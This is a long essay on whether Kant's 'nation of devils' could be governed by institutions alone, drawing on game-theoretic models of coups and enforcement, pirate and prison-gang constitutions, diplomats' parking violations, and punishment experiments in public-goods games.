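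In *Emergencies and Criminal Law in Kant's Legal Philosophy*, Mertens (2017) discusses this alongside Kant's remarks on duels. A soldier whose comrades suspect him of cowardice can clear his name only by risking death, because the law cannot clear it for him. Prudent devils may care little for honour, but they will break the law if they are sure to lose everything by obeying it.

Other breaches are large enough to end the state. Suppose a devil would gain 10,000 by seizing power and lose 500 if he tried and failed. If he succeeds, he controls the courts and nobody will punish him. The law deters him only if his chance of success is below about 5 per cent. The state must also stop devils who misjudge their chances. If one reckless devil tried each year with a 1 per cent chance of success, the state would more likely than not fall within seventy years. It can survive thousands of thefts but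 not one successful coup, so for crimes of this kind Bark is right that enforcement has to be close to perfect.

Finally, rivals may collude. Ten merchants who all water their wine could agree not to report one another. But this pact is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since each merchant would do better by exposing the others and collecting the reward. This time the temptation to cheat helps enforce the law, and the state can strengthen it by pardoning the first merchant who reports the others.

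But the merchants can discipline each other as honest traders discipline cheats, by shutting out anyone who breaks the pact. A merchant who expects the pact to bring him 100 a year for another ten years would lose about 1,000 by exposing it, so a reward of 500 won't tempt him. The state would have to offer him more than he expects to earn from the pact, or keep bringing in newcomers who have no share in it.

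If the conspiracy grows large enough, the state may not dare to punish it even after discovering it. Mertens explains that Kant thought every accomplice to a murder deserves death, but allowed the sovereign to impose a lighter sentence when there are so many accomplices that executing them all would endanger the state. A devil who knew about this exception would have a reason to recruit more accomplices.

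## Who founds the state, and who restrains its rulers?

Rewards for informers and fines for thieves work only if a state already exists to pay and collect them. In a nation of devils, the paymaster and the judge are devils too. Kant's argument doesn't explain how devils would come to have a state or why the devils who run it would obey its laws.

### A founder with an army

In *On the Opposition Between Morality and Politics with Respect to Perpetual Peace*, the first appendix to his essay, Kant discusses how states begin. He grants that each member of a people may want to live under a lawful constitution. But they must all will it together, and no individual can bring that about. In practice only force can unite them into a state, and public law comes later. Kant adds that we can hardly expect a man who has just forced a horde into a nation to be scrupulous enough to let it choose its own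 constitution.

Intelligent devils would all be better off under law, but each would rather free-ride on whoever pays for the police and judges, so each would wait for someone else to start. A conqueror has no reason to wait, because he can tax the people he subdues, and they will have more for him to tax if they stop robbing one another.

So devils could probably have a state, but it would be a despotism rather than a republic, and its founder would exempt himself from every law he made. Kant knew of this difficulty, and in the appendix he reports the worldly objection that a man who once has power will not let the people prescribe laws for him.

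### Could devils agree to a republic?

Lazos (2009), in *Demonios con entendimiento* ("Devils with understanding"), argues that Kant shows less than he claims. Lazos accepts that civil law can bind devils, whom he compares to a shopkeeper who is honest only because it is good for business. But in his view it doesn't follow that a nation of devils could agree to the contract that founds a lawful state.

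Kant called this the "original contract" and thought it differed from every other contract. People usually make agreements to get something they happen to want, and the agreement lapses when they have it. In the original contract, living together under law is itself the end, and one that everybody ought to have. A devil can't enter a pact for the pact's own sake. Nature can't give him the motive either, because on Kant's account it can develop people's skill and discipline but can't determine their ends. Lazos concludes that nature can bring people close to the founding contract but never all the way to it.

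This is a good objection to the idea that devils could found a republic on principle. But as Lazos also explains, the original contract is not an event. It is an idea that Kant uses to judge whether a state is legitimate, by asking whether a whole people could have agreed to its laws. Nobody has to sign anything. If a conqueror's descendants ended up, for entirely selfish reasons, with laws that passed this test, the devils would have a republic that none of them had wanted for its own sake. Lazos's argument leaves that possibility open, although he is right that Kant gives no reason in the devils passage to expect it. (Clohesy's outside lawgiver would avoid the problem, but only because he isn't a devil.)

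### A king who gives his power away

Taylor (2006), in *Democratic Transitions and the Progress of Absolutism in Kant's Political Thought*, finds in Kant's other writings an account of how a selfish ruler might produce a republic without meaning to. This ruler is an absolute monarch competing with other states for wealth and military strength. He lifts restrictions on trade because richer subjects pay more tax. He tolerates different religions to keep the peace at home and free his troops for use elsewhere. He lets his subjects educate themselves and criticise the administration in print because some of the criticism will help him run it better. He may set up an advisory assembly to hear complaints before they turn into riots. When he runs out of money, he gives the assembly some control over taxes.

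On Taylor's reading, each of these steps can serve the monarch's short-run interest, even though together they end his absolute power. A strong army protects the process by keeping order while people learn to argue. Kant praised the kind of ruler who could say: "Argue as much as you will and about what you will; only obey!"

The scholar Allen Rosen doubted that self-interest would lead a king to let his subjects govern themselves, even if freer trade and freer thought made them ready to. Rosen thought Kant had to rely on a vague hope that rulers would receive a better moral education. Taylor replies with Kant's own example of Louis XVI, who called the Estates General, France's long-dormant representative assembly, in 1789 because he could not manage the state's debts. Kant argued that Louis gave the people the power to make laws by leaving them to distribute the burden of these debts, and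 that his sovereignty then disappeared completely.

The example answers Rosen, but it is hard to apply to devils. Kant calls Louis's decision a very serious error of judgement, and Taylor accepts that the whole process apparently depends on short-sightedness. A devil king with enough understanding would see where his concessions were leading and stop before they cost him his throne.

The ruler might still share power if he expected to lose more by keeping it. Suppose absolute rule is worth 100 to him, but he has a 40 per cent chance of losing everything to a stronger neighbour, so it is worth 60 on average. Suppose also that ruling with a parliament is worth 70, and that the parliament would lend him enough money to cut the risk to 10 per cent. Sharing power is then worth 63 on average, so he will call a parliament. If the original risk were only 20 per cent, absolute rule would be worth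 80 and he would keep it.

A far-sighted devil will therefore reform only if he has a dangerous neighbour and believes that sharing power will make his state stronger. Kant wasn't sure that it would. In the appendix he writes that despotism makes a state stronger against foreign enemies, and that a state can't be expected to give up despotism while other states might conquer it. The threat that makes the king need a parliament may therefore also persuade him that having one is too dangerous.

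Perhaps one careless king in a long dynasty would be enough for a republic to begin. Kant held that a people who have established a republic need not return power to their former ruler. But this is a claim about what they may rightfully do, and it does not prevent a devil from seizing power. Napoleon took power in France in 1799, ten years after Louis's mistake.

### Does a republic need some good people?

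Kant had been much gloomier in *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784). He called achieving a society that administers justice universally the greatest problem for the human species, and wrote that nothing entirely straight can be made from timber as crooked as humankind. The philosopher Paul Guyer finds this puzzling in *The crooked timber of mankind* (2009). Courts and penalties exist because people are crooked, so he asks why crookedness should make justice so hard to achieve. He also asks why humans can't solve the problem if devils can, as Kant wrote eleven years later.

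Guyer's solution is that the subjects of a just state can be as selfish as they like, but its rulers, who set up and administer the laws, must "be moved by morality rather than mere prudence". On this reading, Kant doesn't mean that a state consisting entirely of devils could be just.

Guyer means the figure Kant calls the moral politician in the appendix, who adopts only political principles that are consistent with morality. When he finds a defect in the constitution, he considers it his duty to repair it, even when this harms his own interests, though he may wait for a good moment if haste would bring the state down. Kant contrasts him with the political moralist, who adjusts morality to suit the statesman's advantage. The political moralist behaves as any clever devil in office would: he seizes power when he can and justifies it afterwards, denies responsibility for the harm he does,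 and keeps his rivals quarrelling.

The appendix supports Guyer in another way. Kant's solution for the devils relies on knowledge of the mechanism of nature, but in the appendix he says that politics based on such knowledge has uncertain results. He says nobody can tell whether severity or flattery is better at keeping a people obedient, or whether one ruler is better than several, because history has examples on every side. Kant thinks duty gives the moral politician much clearer guidance, but devils would have only this uncertain knowledge to guide them.

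But Kant doesn't write that a republic is impossible without moral politicians, and Beade (2017), in *La Constitución republicana y el pueblo de demonios*, denies that he believed it. According to Beade, the two works address different problems. In the 1784 essay, Kant asks whether people could ever achieve a perfectly just constitution, while in the devils passage he asks whether they could establish a legitimate state at all. If even a legitimate state required rulers to undergo a complete moral conversion, we would have to give up on republics, because rulers have selfish inclinations like everybody else. Kant also thought that holding power inevitably damages a person's judgement, which is why he didn't want philosophers to be kings, so it would be strange for him to make the state depend on its rulers' virtue.

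Beade's distinction shows that Kant doesn't contradict himself, since an imperfect solution may be possible where a perfect one is not. It also explains how Kant could list people's good will to accept a perfect constitution among the conditions for achieving one, yet claim that devils, who have no good will, could be governed. But Guyer's practical worry remains, because even a very imperfect republic has to stop its rulers from doing whatever they please, and rulers without a conscience would need some other restraint.

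### The master who needs a master

Kant stated this difficulty himself in the sixth proposition of the 1784 essay. A human being, he wrote, is an animal that needs a master, because he will abuse his freedom if nobody forces him to respect other people's. But the master is also a human being, so he needs a master too. Beade points out that this is true whether the master is a king or an aristocracy, because anyone with nobody above him to enforce the law will abuse his power.

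This is the problem of the guardians, named after the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who will guard the guards. A nation of devils has it in its purest form. An inspector can watch the judges, but he will take bribes unless someone watches him, and a third devil appointed to do that would need watching too.

Part of Kant's answer is to divide power. In his *Doctrine of Right*, as Taylor reads it, a legislature elected by the citizens controls taxes and must consent to war. It can reform the ruler's administration or depose him, but it can't punish him. The ban on punishment may be shrewd, because a ruler who faces execution as well as removal has more reason to fight, but it also makes an attempt at absolute power less risky for him. If he commands the army and ignores a vote to depose him, the outcome depends on whether his soldiers obey him.

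Kant doesn't allow the people to step in instead. They may criticise the ruler in print, and their representatives may resist him by legal means, but subjects who rebel do wrong and deserve punishment, however bad the government. His reasons raise the problem of the guardians again. A people exists as a single body with a common will only through its state. If the people and the ruler disagree about whether he has broken the constitution, someone would have to judge between them, and that judge would be a new sovereign above the old one.

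Friedrich Gentz, a former student of Kant's who had become a conservative writer, objected in 1793 that this left people at the mercy of a ruler whose sense of duty was a very unreliable safeguard. He thought only a constitution built on experience, with carefully divided powers, could make rebellion unnecessary.

Kant's ban on revolution would not restrain devils, who don't avoid things because they are wrong. He also holds, in the appendix, that failed rebels deserve to be punished, but that if a revolution produces a more lawful constitution, nobody may force the people back to the old one. A devil deciding whether to revolt would compare the prize with the risk. His ruler would do the same, and would behave better if he expected oppression to cause a revolt.

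A recognised right to resist could still be useful to devils as a signal. If everyone knew that people had the right to resist a ruler who cancelled an election, each devil would have some reason to expect others to rise up if a ruler did so. Without such a right, he has to guess how much abuse his neighbours will tolerate, and a mistake could get him killed.

### Officials who watch one another

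A ruler can't collect taxes or arrest his opponents by himself. He needs officials and soldiers, and each of them has to decide whether to carry out his orders. Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who took Juvenal's question as the title of his 2007 Nobel lecture, argued that a theory of institutions also has to explain how enforcers behave. Such a theory doesn't need a final guardian above all the others. Officials can guard one another if each obeys the law because he expects the rest to act against him if he breaks it.

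Suppose that a ruler gives an illegal order, such as arresting the legislature, to ten officials. It succeeds if at least six of them carry it out. Each official who joins in gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 50 if it fails, while refusing pays nothing. If p is the chance of success once he has joined, an official can expect

**10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50**

This is above zero only when p is more than five sixths, about 83 per cent, so an official will refuse unless he is fairly sure that enough others will join.

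If an official expects all nine colleagues to refuse, he will refuse too, because joining alone would cost him 50. The others reason the same way, so the order fails. If he expects all nine to join, he will join for the reward of 10, because success is certain. The others do the same, and the legislature goes to prison. The same ten devils, with the same rewards, can therefore sustain either lawful rule or a coup. No split in which some join and others refuse is stable. If exactly six joined, for example, each of the other four would want to join too, since the order would succeed anyway.

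The ruler and the state can both try to change the odds.

| Change to the example | An official joins only if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| None | 83% |
| A failed attempt costs each participant 200 instead of 50 | 95% |
| Success brings each participant 100 instead of 10 | 33% |
| After a success, the ruler takes 40 from each official who refused | 50% |

A ruler who promises large spoils, or threatens to purge the officials who stay out, can make nervous devils join on much weaker evidence. Heavier penalties have the opposite effect. But no penalty can rule out the coup, because if everyone joins, nobody is left to impose it. A reward for reporting the plot cannot rule out the coup either, because the officials who would have to pay it may all be in the plot.

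Kaushik Basu generalises this point in *The Republic of Beliefs* (2018). He argues that a law by itself is only ink on paper, and that it affects conduct by changing what people, including the police and judges, expect one another to do. On this view, the devils' constitution would consist largely of their expectations about each other, and a ruler could destroy it while leaving the text unchanged.

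### What makes officials expect obedience to the law?

Roger Myerson gives one reason why even a selfish founder might create the right expectations. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), he considers a leader who needs supporters to win power and promises them rewards. Once the leader has won, he would rather keep the money, and supporters who foresee this won't fight for him. He can recruit more of them by organising them into a court where they can share their complaints and bring him down together if he cheats any of them.

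A devil with understanding would see the advantage of this arrangement and, unlike Louis XVI, would accept a limit on his power because he had thought ahead. But the court protects only the supporters he needs. Ten captains who can depose their leader might use him to rob everyone else, and they would punish him only for keeping more than his share. The captains and their leader would already be a small society under rules, but the peasants outside it would be no better off.

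A republic requires that the people who can jointly stop the ruler include the people he might rob. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997), Barry Weingast models a ruler who faces two groups of citizens and can't survive if both oppose him. The ruler can still rob one group if he shares the proceeds with the other. The political moralist's habit of setting rivals against each other works the same way. The groups could protect themselves by agreeing to defend each other, but they may disagree about which acts count as an attack. A constitution can help by settling this in advance.

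Clear rules also matter to the ten officials. Suppose that the ruler's order is ambiguous, and that each official has an independent 70 per cent chance of thinking it legal and carrying it out. For an official who knows it is illegal, the probability that at least five of his nine colleagues will join is about 90 per cent. That is above his threshold of 83 per cent, so he will join too. If the order were less plausible and each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of accepting it, the probability would fall to about 73 per cent and he would refuse. A cunning ruler will therefore begin with orders that are only slightly illegal.

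Kant's test of publicity can help here, although he meant it as a test of justice. As Lazos explains, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if the person planning it can't announce his principle without defeating his purpose. A ruler who intends to keep the law can say so openly, and the announcement makes it easier for officials to count on one another. Officials planning a coup usually have to find out in secret whom they can trust. But a ruler who already expects officials to obey can announce an illegal order to the whole country, and then publicity will help him.

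Once officials expect one another to uphold the law, self-interest is enough to make them do it, whether or not they are good. Guyer's claim is therefore too strong as an account of how a state maintains itself, but it is more persuasive about how a state begins. The first officials have no history of lawful conduct to go by, and calculation alone can't tell them which outcome to expect. A despot's officials start from an even worse position, since they have always seen one another obey him.

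A few honest officials would make a coup much harder. Suppose a self-interested official thinks each colleague who might join has the same independent chance of doing so. If all ten officials are devils, he will join if he puts that chance above about 65 per cent. If two are known to be honest and certain to refuse, the threshold rises to about 79 per cent. With four honest officials, he needs all five of the other devils to join, and the threshold is 96 per cent. Five honest officials make the coup impossible. Fanatics, who will join whatever happens, have the opposite effect. If there are five of them, any devil can guarantee success by joining.

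Even if no official is honest, the devils' belief that some might be could have some of this effect. In an ordinary state, a plotter can't be sure which of his colleagues have a conscience, and approaching the wrong one could ruin him. Kant's devils keep secret their wish to be exempt from the law, so they might overestimate one another's honesty. But a devil intelligent enough to understand his own motives would probably guess that his colleagues share them, and the more confident he was of this, the less he would fear asking them to join a coup.

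## Have people without good will been governed by rules alone?

No state has ever consisted entirely of devils, so nobody has tested Kant's claim directly. But some groups live under conditions like those he describes. Criminals can't ask a court to enforce their bargains, and they have good reason to distrust one another. Diplomats with legal immunity can break some laws without being punished. Economists can also offer strangers in a laboratory money for being selfish and observe how they behave under different rules.

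### A captain and a quartermaster

The economist Peter Leeson studied early eighteenth-century pirate crews in *An-arrgh-chy* (2007). A typical crew had about eighty armed men. Many came from merchant ships, where captains had almost unlimited power and some used it to beat sailors, cut their rations and withhold their pay. As pirates they still needed a commander, because they couldn't vote in the middle of a battle, but a captain with that much power could rob them too.

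Pirate crews kept their captains from abusing their power by dividing it between two elected officers. The captain had absolute command, but only while they were chasing or fighting another ship. The quartermaster handed out the food, divided the plunder, settled quarrels and punished offenders, so a captain who wanted to cheat his men controlled neither their food nor their money. The crew could vote either man out, and Leeson mentions one crew that went through thirteen captains in a few months.

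Crews also wrote articles, which each man accepted before sailing. Under the articles of Bartholomew Roberts's crew, the captain and the quartermaster each received two shares of the plunder, the other officers a little less, and everyone else one share. Anyone who defrauded the company of even a dollar was to be marooned.

Leeson attributes this to the pirates' circumstances rather than their good character. Merchant ships belonged to investors on land, who wanted a captain powerful enough to protect their property from the crew. Pirates had stolen their ship and owned it together, so they had no absent investors to please. A pirate captain who cheated his crew also had to keep living among eighty armed men.

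Pirate crews are a surprisingly good case for Kant. Guyer thought that the people who set up and administer just laws must be moved by morality, yet pirates set up elections and divided powers. But their crews were small, everyone aboard knew everyone else, and most crews lasted only a few years. Their constitutions also didn't protect the people they robbed.

### Government from a prison cell

Prisoners have a harder problem than pirates because they can't leave. Skarbek (2024), in *The political economy of criminal governance*, describes how a California prison gang called Nuestra Familia dealt with it. The gang began in the 1960s to protect its members, mostly Hispanic prisoners from rural Northern California. Recruits usually have to assault or kill an enemy to get in, and they join for life. They would be stuck with any leaders who preyed on members, so the founders wrote a constitution.

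It describes the gang's General as having unlimited power, but other clauses limit him. He commands up to ten Captains, usually in different prisons. In peacetime he can dismiss a Captain, but the Captain's men elect the replacement. If all the Captains sign an impeachment, the General loses his authority as soon as they present it. The highest-ranking Captain then takes over, so he has a reason to watch the General closely.

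The General's position is still strong. If each of ten Captains had an independent 80 per cent chance of signing, they would all sign only about 11 per cent of the time. The General also ranks the Captains and chooses his own successor. Any attempt on his life puts the gang into a state of war, during which he can appoint Captains without an election, so a devil in his position might prefer the war to continue. Skarbek says that the system has changed and doesn't work perfectly, but the gang has lasted for about sixty years and still attracts recruits.

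The Mexican Mafia, a rival prison gang, governs people outside its membership. It has about 300 full members, many of them behind bars, and taxes the Hispanic street gangs of Los Angeles, which have an estimated 21,000 members, usually at 25 to 30 per cent of revenue. The street gangs are armed and outnumber the Mexican Mafia by about seventy to one, but they pay because their members expect to go to jail, where the Mexican Mafia's allies can attack them. Nearly half of the people on parole in Los Angeles in 2004 were back in prison within three years. Even a dealer who expects to stay free may pay to protect a brother inside. The Maravilla gangs of East Los Angeles refused to pay from 1993 to 2006, and their members suffered constant assaults and stabbings in jail.

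The Mexican Mafia provides some government in return. It settles disputes and protects paying gangs from thieves. In the 1990s it banned drive-by shootings because they brought police attention to every gang, though no single gang had a reason to stop. Skarbek explains this with Mancur Olson's theory of the stationary bandit, a robber who expects to tax the same people for years and so, like Kant's conqueror, gains by keeping order among them.

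The Mexican Mafia's rule over street gangs is a despotism rather than a republic, because the gangs have no vote. It also covers only people the Mexican Mafia can threaten in jail. That excludes Black and white street gangs, whose members have their own protectors there, and dealers in Santa Clara County, where Nuestra Familia controls the jails.

Much of this evidence comes from the authorities. *Governance and Prison Gangs* (Skarbek, 2011) relies on federal indictments and other legal documents, and prosecutors have reason to make a gang look well organised. The gangs also rely on more than self-interest. A special agent of California's prison service told an interviewer that some prisoners would attack a defaulter because they were so loyal to the Mexican Mafia. Others do it out of fear, or for money or status. A devil could share all of these motives except loyalty.

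### Diplomats who didn't have to pay

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations who got parking tickets in New York could not be made to pay them, because they had diplomatic immunity. From November 1997 to the end of 2002, they ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the city's records to compare officials from 149 countries, most of whom worked in the same part of Manhattan and none of whom faced any real penalty.

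Devils would have parked illegally whenever it was convenient, and some of the diplomats did. Kuwait's nine diplomats averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, or about one every working day, and Egypt's averaged 141. But the diplomats of Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had none. Diplomats from more corrupt countries generally had more unpaid tickets. Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's level of corruption to Norway's is associated with about 80 per cent fewer violations.

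In October 2002, the State Department allowed the city to take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets. The city did this to cars from thirty countries, and unpaid violations fell immediately by about 98 per cent. The average for Kuwaiti diplomats fell from 249 unpaid tickets each per year to 0.15, or one every six or seven years.

This may be the best evidence for what Kant says about conduct. People who had broken a rule almost every day started keeping it that autumn, and they can't all have become better people in that time. It also counts against Bark's worry that one successful violation leads to others until order collapses, because the city stopped nearly all the violations, though not every one.

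The conditions were unusually favourable, though. An illegally parked car stands in a public street with a number plate on it, so the offence is easy to detect and trace. Bribery and forgery are much harder to detect. The case also doesn't test the problem of the guardians, because outsiders, the police and the State Department, enforced the rule, and the diplomats didn't have to take away their own plates.

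Violations became rare everywhere under the penalty, but the more corrupt countries still had more of them, by roughly the same proportion as before.

### Paying to punish a stranger

Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, created a small society in which enforcing a rule never paid. They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. A student could keep the tokens or put some into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Contributing a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 and earned the other three 1.2 between them. If everyone contributed everything, each would finish with 32 tokens instead of 20, but each did better by contributing nothing whatever the others did. This is a prisoner's dilemma for four players. (Researchers have since had language models play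 games of this kind.)

The students played ten rounds like this and ten more in which they could punish. After seeing what the others had contributed, a student could pay to reduce someone's earnings. One punishment point took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for the round and cost the punisher 1 token, while ten points took everything and cost 30. Some groups stayed together for all ten rounds. In others the experimenters shuffled the students after every round, so a punisher could expect almost no later benefit from the person he punished.

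Devils would contribute nothing under any of these conditions. In the last round, punishing someone costs money and can't improve later behaviour, so no devil would do it. Since they would all foresee this, nobody would fear punishment and nobody would contribute. The same reasoning applies to the round before, and so on back to the first.

The students behaved quite differently. Their average contributions in the final round, out of 20 tokens, were:

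| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled groups | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups | 3.2 | 18.2 |

When the students could not punish each other, they ended up contributing close to nothing, as devils would. When they could, 82.5 per cent of those in fixed groups contributed everything in the last round. Students who contributed far less than the rest of their group lost on average about two thirds of their earnings for the round to punishment. Fehr and Gächter link the punishment to anger, since free-riding aroused strong negative emotions in the students who had cooperated.

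This shows that selfish people will behave if they fear punishment, but it doesn't show that rules alone are enough. The punishers gave up their own money to discipline people whose better behavior would mostly benefit somebody else. A devil wouldn't do that, though he would report a rival to win customers or collect a reward.

Fehr and Gächter also draw on a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which only some people care about fairness. A selfish minority can ruin cooperation for a fair-minded majority if there is no punishment, but once people can punish each other, even a fair-minded minority can be enough to keep everybody cooperating. So a good institution can work with rather little good will, though the model doesn't show that it can work with none.

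### Would people choose to live under penalties?

In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had groups of twelve play a similar game for thirty rounds. In each round, every player chose between a community where members could reward and punish one another and one where they couldn't. A punisher paid 1 token to take 3 from somebody else. Most players chose the community without sanctions at first, but by the last round about 93 per cent had moved to the one with them. Members there contributed 19 of their 20 tokens on average, compared with 3 in the other community, and earned more.

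The original experiment had only 84 participants. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. In five laboratories, the result met every test the researchers had set in advance. It was weaker in Oxford and Warsaw, where the difference in earnings was too small to rule out chance. In Oxford, only 64 per cent of players chose the sanctions in the last round.

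Nobody conquered these players or forced them to move, which suggests one way a state might begin. A devil could have made the same choice, because he does well by joining a community where others punish free-riders, provided that they really do it. But he wouldn't take his turn at punishing, so in a community of devils nobody would use the sanctions.

People can also punish those who cooperate. In 2008, Gächter and two other colleagues reported on a similar game played in sixteen cities around the world. In some cities, players often punished people who had contributed more than they had, which the researchers called antisocial punishment. The motive might be revenge for earlier punishment, or resentment of people who make others look bad. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation. The researchers concluded that punishment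 benefits a group only when strong norms of cooperation accompany it.

Institutions can prevent some antisocial punishment. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation*, Fehr and Williams (2018) let players move between groups with different sanctions and agree on what everyone should contribute. Antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges decided the punishments. But Fehr and Williams think the agreed norm guided the judges, and a devil acting as judge would follow it only if he gained by doing so.

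### When a fine makes things worse

So far, penalties have mostly made people behave better, but they may also weaken the motives that led some people to behave well without them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume advised people writing constitutions to assume that every man is a knave. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey replied in the title of a 1997 article, *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*. Frey worried that when laws treat citizens as cheats, honest citizens conclude that they aren't trusted, and some of them stop being honest.

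The best-known evidence comes from ten day-care centres in Haifa, which Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini described in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to wait. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, less than three dollars, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Lateness then rose to about twice its previous level and stayed there after the centres dropped the fine some weeks later.

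Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found something similar in a Swiss village that was a possible site for storing nuclear waste. About half the residents said they would accept the site. When asked again with an offer of generous yearly compensation, only about a quarter said yes.

A fine of 10 shekels should make a selfish parent late less often. The usual explanation for why parents came late more often is that they had felt guilty about keeping the teacher, and the fine turned her time into something they could buy. If so, the experiment is not evidence against Kant's claim about devils, because devils wouldn't have felt guilty in the first place. It still matters a great deal for ordinary people, because Kant brought in the devils to show that ordinary people could have a republic, and the best constitution for devils could make human beings behave worse.

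Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation based on self-interest. Before the fine, parents didn't know what a centre might do if they were often late. They learned from the fine that the worst they had to expect was a small charge. If this explanation is right, devils would also have come late more often, and they would have continued after the fine ended because they had learned how lenient the centre was. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right.

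The New York diplomats reacted to a penalty in the opposite way, and the simplest explanation is that losing their diplomatic plates was a heavy penalty. If a penalty is heavy enough and the offence is easy to see, it may not matter much whether the penalty also weakens people's consciences. It matters more for offences that the state rarely detects, such as keeping a purse found on an empty road, because a constitution that had weakened people's consciences would have no other way to prevent these offences.

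The size of an incentive isn't all that matters, however. In *The Moral Economy* (2016), the economist Samuel Bowles contrasts Haifa with Ireland, where a small tax on plastic bags in 2002 cut their use by more than 90 per cent within weeks. The Irish government had run a publicity campaign about the harm bags did, so shoppers could take the tax to mean that using them was wrong. The day-care centres gave parents no such explanation. Bowles concludes that incentives can strengthen moral motives as well as weaken them, depending on what people think the incentives mean. Frey's title is therefore too sweeping, although a message about right and wrong works only on people who care about right and wrong.

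### Does good law make good people?

Kant expected the moral education of a people to follow from a good constitution, which is nearly the reverse of Frey's worry. The parking records give Kant some support. Officials from well-governed countries obeyed the law in a city that couldn't punish them, and they may have learned the habit at home, where the police could. But it's equally possible that those countries were well governed because their people were already honest.

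Changes over time are a little more informative. Fisman and Miguel followed individual diplomats and found that unpaid tickets became more frequent the longer a diplomat lived in New York. The proportional increase was fastest among officials from the least corrupt countries, who started from a very low level, and almost all of it came before the city began to enforce the rules. The difference between countries is less certain, because it loses statistical significance when diplomats are compared only with their own records over time. Still, the habit of obedience, wherever it came from, seems to have weakened where disobedience had no consequences. Fisman and Miguel couldn't test whether enforcement later made the diplomats more honest in a lasting way, which is what Kant would have wanted to know.

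Fehr and Gächter's results allow a rough test of whether living under effective rules makes people more cooperative without them. Some of the fixed groups played the rounds with punishment first, then contributed about 7.4 tokens on average over the ten rounds after it ended. Groups that had never experienced punishment contributed 7.6. In the shuffled groups, the averages were about 3.4 after punishment and 4.5 without any earlier punishment. Ten rounds under an effective institution hadn't made the students any more cooperative once it was removed. However, the experiment lasted only an afternoon, and Kant was thinking of change over generations.

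The German legal scholar Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde went further in a 1967 essay, writing that the liberal, secular state depends on conditions it cannot itself guarantee. Such a state leaves its citizens free, so it relies on their moral convictions, and on what they have in common, to keep that freedom within bounds. If it tried to produce these convictions by force, it would no longer be liberal.

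Böckenförde could accept that penalties got the diplomats to park legally. But a state of devils would need equally strong penalties for every rule, including those about keeping promises, giving evidence and paying taxes, and it would need them for the police too. New York didn't have to watch the Norwegians. A government that had to watch everyone all the time might keep order, but it's hard to see how its citizens would be free in the way Kant's republic requires.

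This argument is about how closely a state can supervise its citizens and still leave them free, and Böckenförde had no measurements to support it. It also doesn't show that a state can do nothing about its citizens' morals, since fair courts and schools may encourage convictions that no law could guarantee. Kant could accept that much. But the argument weakens his evidence from existing states, because many of their people, like the Norwegians in New York, would probably have kept the law anyway.

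## Does intelligence help self-interested agents to cooperate?

A state would need to monitor its devils far less if they kept some agreements because they could see that doing so was in their interest. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a clever egoist would keep agreements for this reason. If he would, devils with more than Kant's minimum of understanding might be easier to govern.

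### The Foole and his neighbours

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes gives the case against keeping agreements to a character he calls the Foole, who holds that there is no such thing as justice. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and call it unjust to break them. But he openly asks why someone who cares about his own good should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it, which is how Kant's devils reason in secret.

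Hobbes's reply covers agreements that the other side has already kept or that a state can enforce. He admits that a cheat may get away with it, but argues that cheating is still unwise because the cheat couldn't have counted on his luck. His main argument is that nobody can defend himself alone, so everyone needs to belong to a group. A group that knew what the Foole thought about agreements would never let him in. He can belong to one only while its members are mistaken about him, and it would be foolish to rely on their mistakes for his survival.

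If Hobbes is right, intelligence should help self-interested agents to cooperate. A cleverer Foole would see how much he stands to lose, and cleverer neighbours would make fewer of the mistakes he depends on. But a clever Foole can also hide what he thinks. In *Hobbes and the Foole* (1997), Kinch Hoekstra distinguished a Foole who announces his principle from one who keeps quiet about it, and argued that Hobbes was answering the first. Kant's devils keep quiet, so Hobbes can warn them only that discovery would be a disaster, and a devil will weigh that against his chance of not being caught. He might never cheat an ally for a small gain, but he would still keep a purse he found on an empty road.

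### A devil who ties his own hands

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to give egoists a reason to keep agreements. He compares a "straightforward maximiser", who does whatever benefits him most at each moment, with a "constrained maximiser", who keeps agreements with people he expects to keep theirs, even when he could gain by cheating them. The constrained maximiser passes up some profitable betrayals, but people will make agreements with him that they would not make with a known cheat.

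This depends on people being able to tell constrained agents from straightforward ones. Gauthier assumes that they can do it better than chance but not perfectly. We can use the devils' payoffs to work out how accurate they need to be. Each agent gets 48 for mutual cooperation and 25 for mutual cheating, and when one cheats the other, the cheat gets 50 and the victim 12. Suppose half the population is constrained, two constrained agents recognise each other 80 per cent of the time, a straightforward agent fools a constrained one 40 per cent of the time, and both agents cheat in all other cases. Constrained agents then average 31.6 and straightforward ones 30. If straightforward agents fooled constrained ones 60 per cent of the time, constrained agents would average 30.3 and straightforward ones 32.5, so it would be better to be straightforward.

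Constrained agents also need enough others like them. When they make up half the population, they come out ahead if they recognise one another at least 1.7 times as often as cheats fool them. When they make up only a tenth, that ratio must be more than six. So a devil who became constrained out of self-interest would probably end up worse off if no others did the same.

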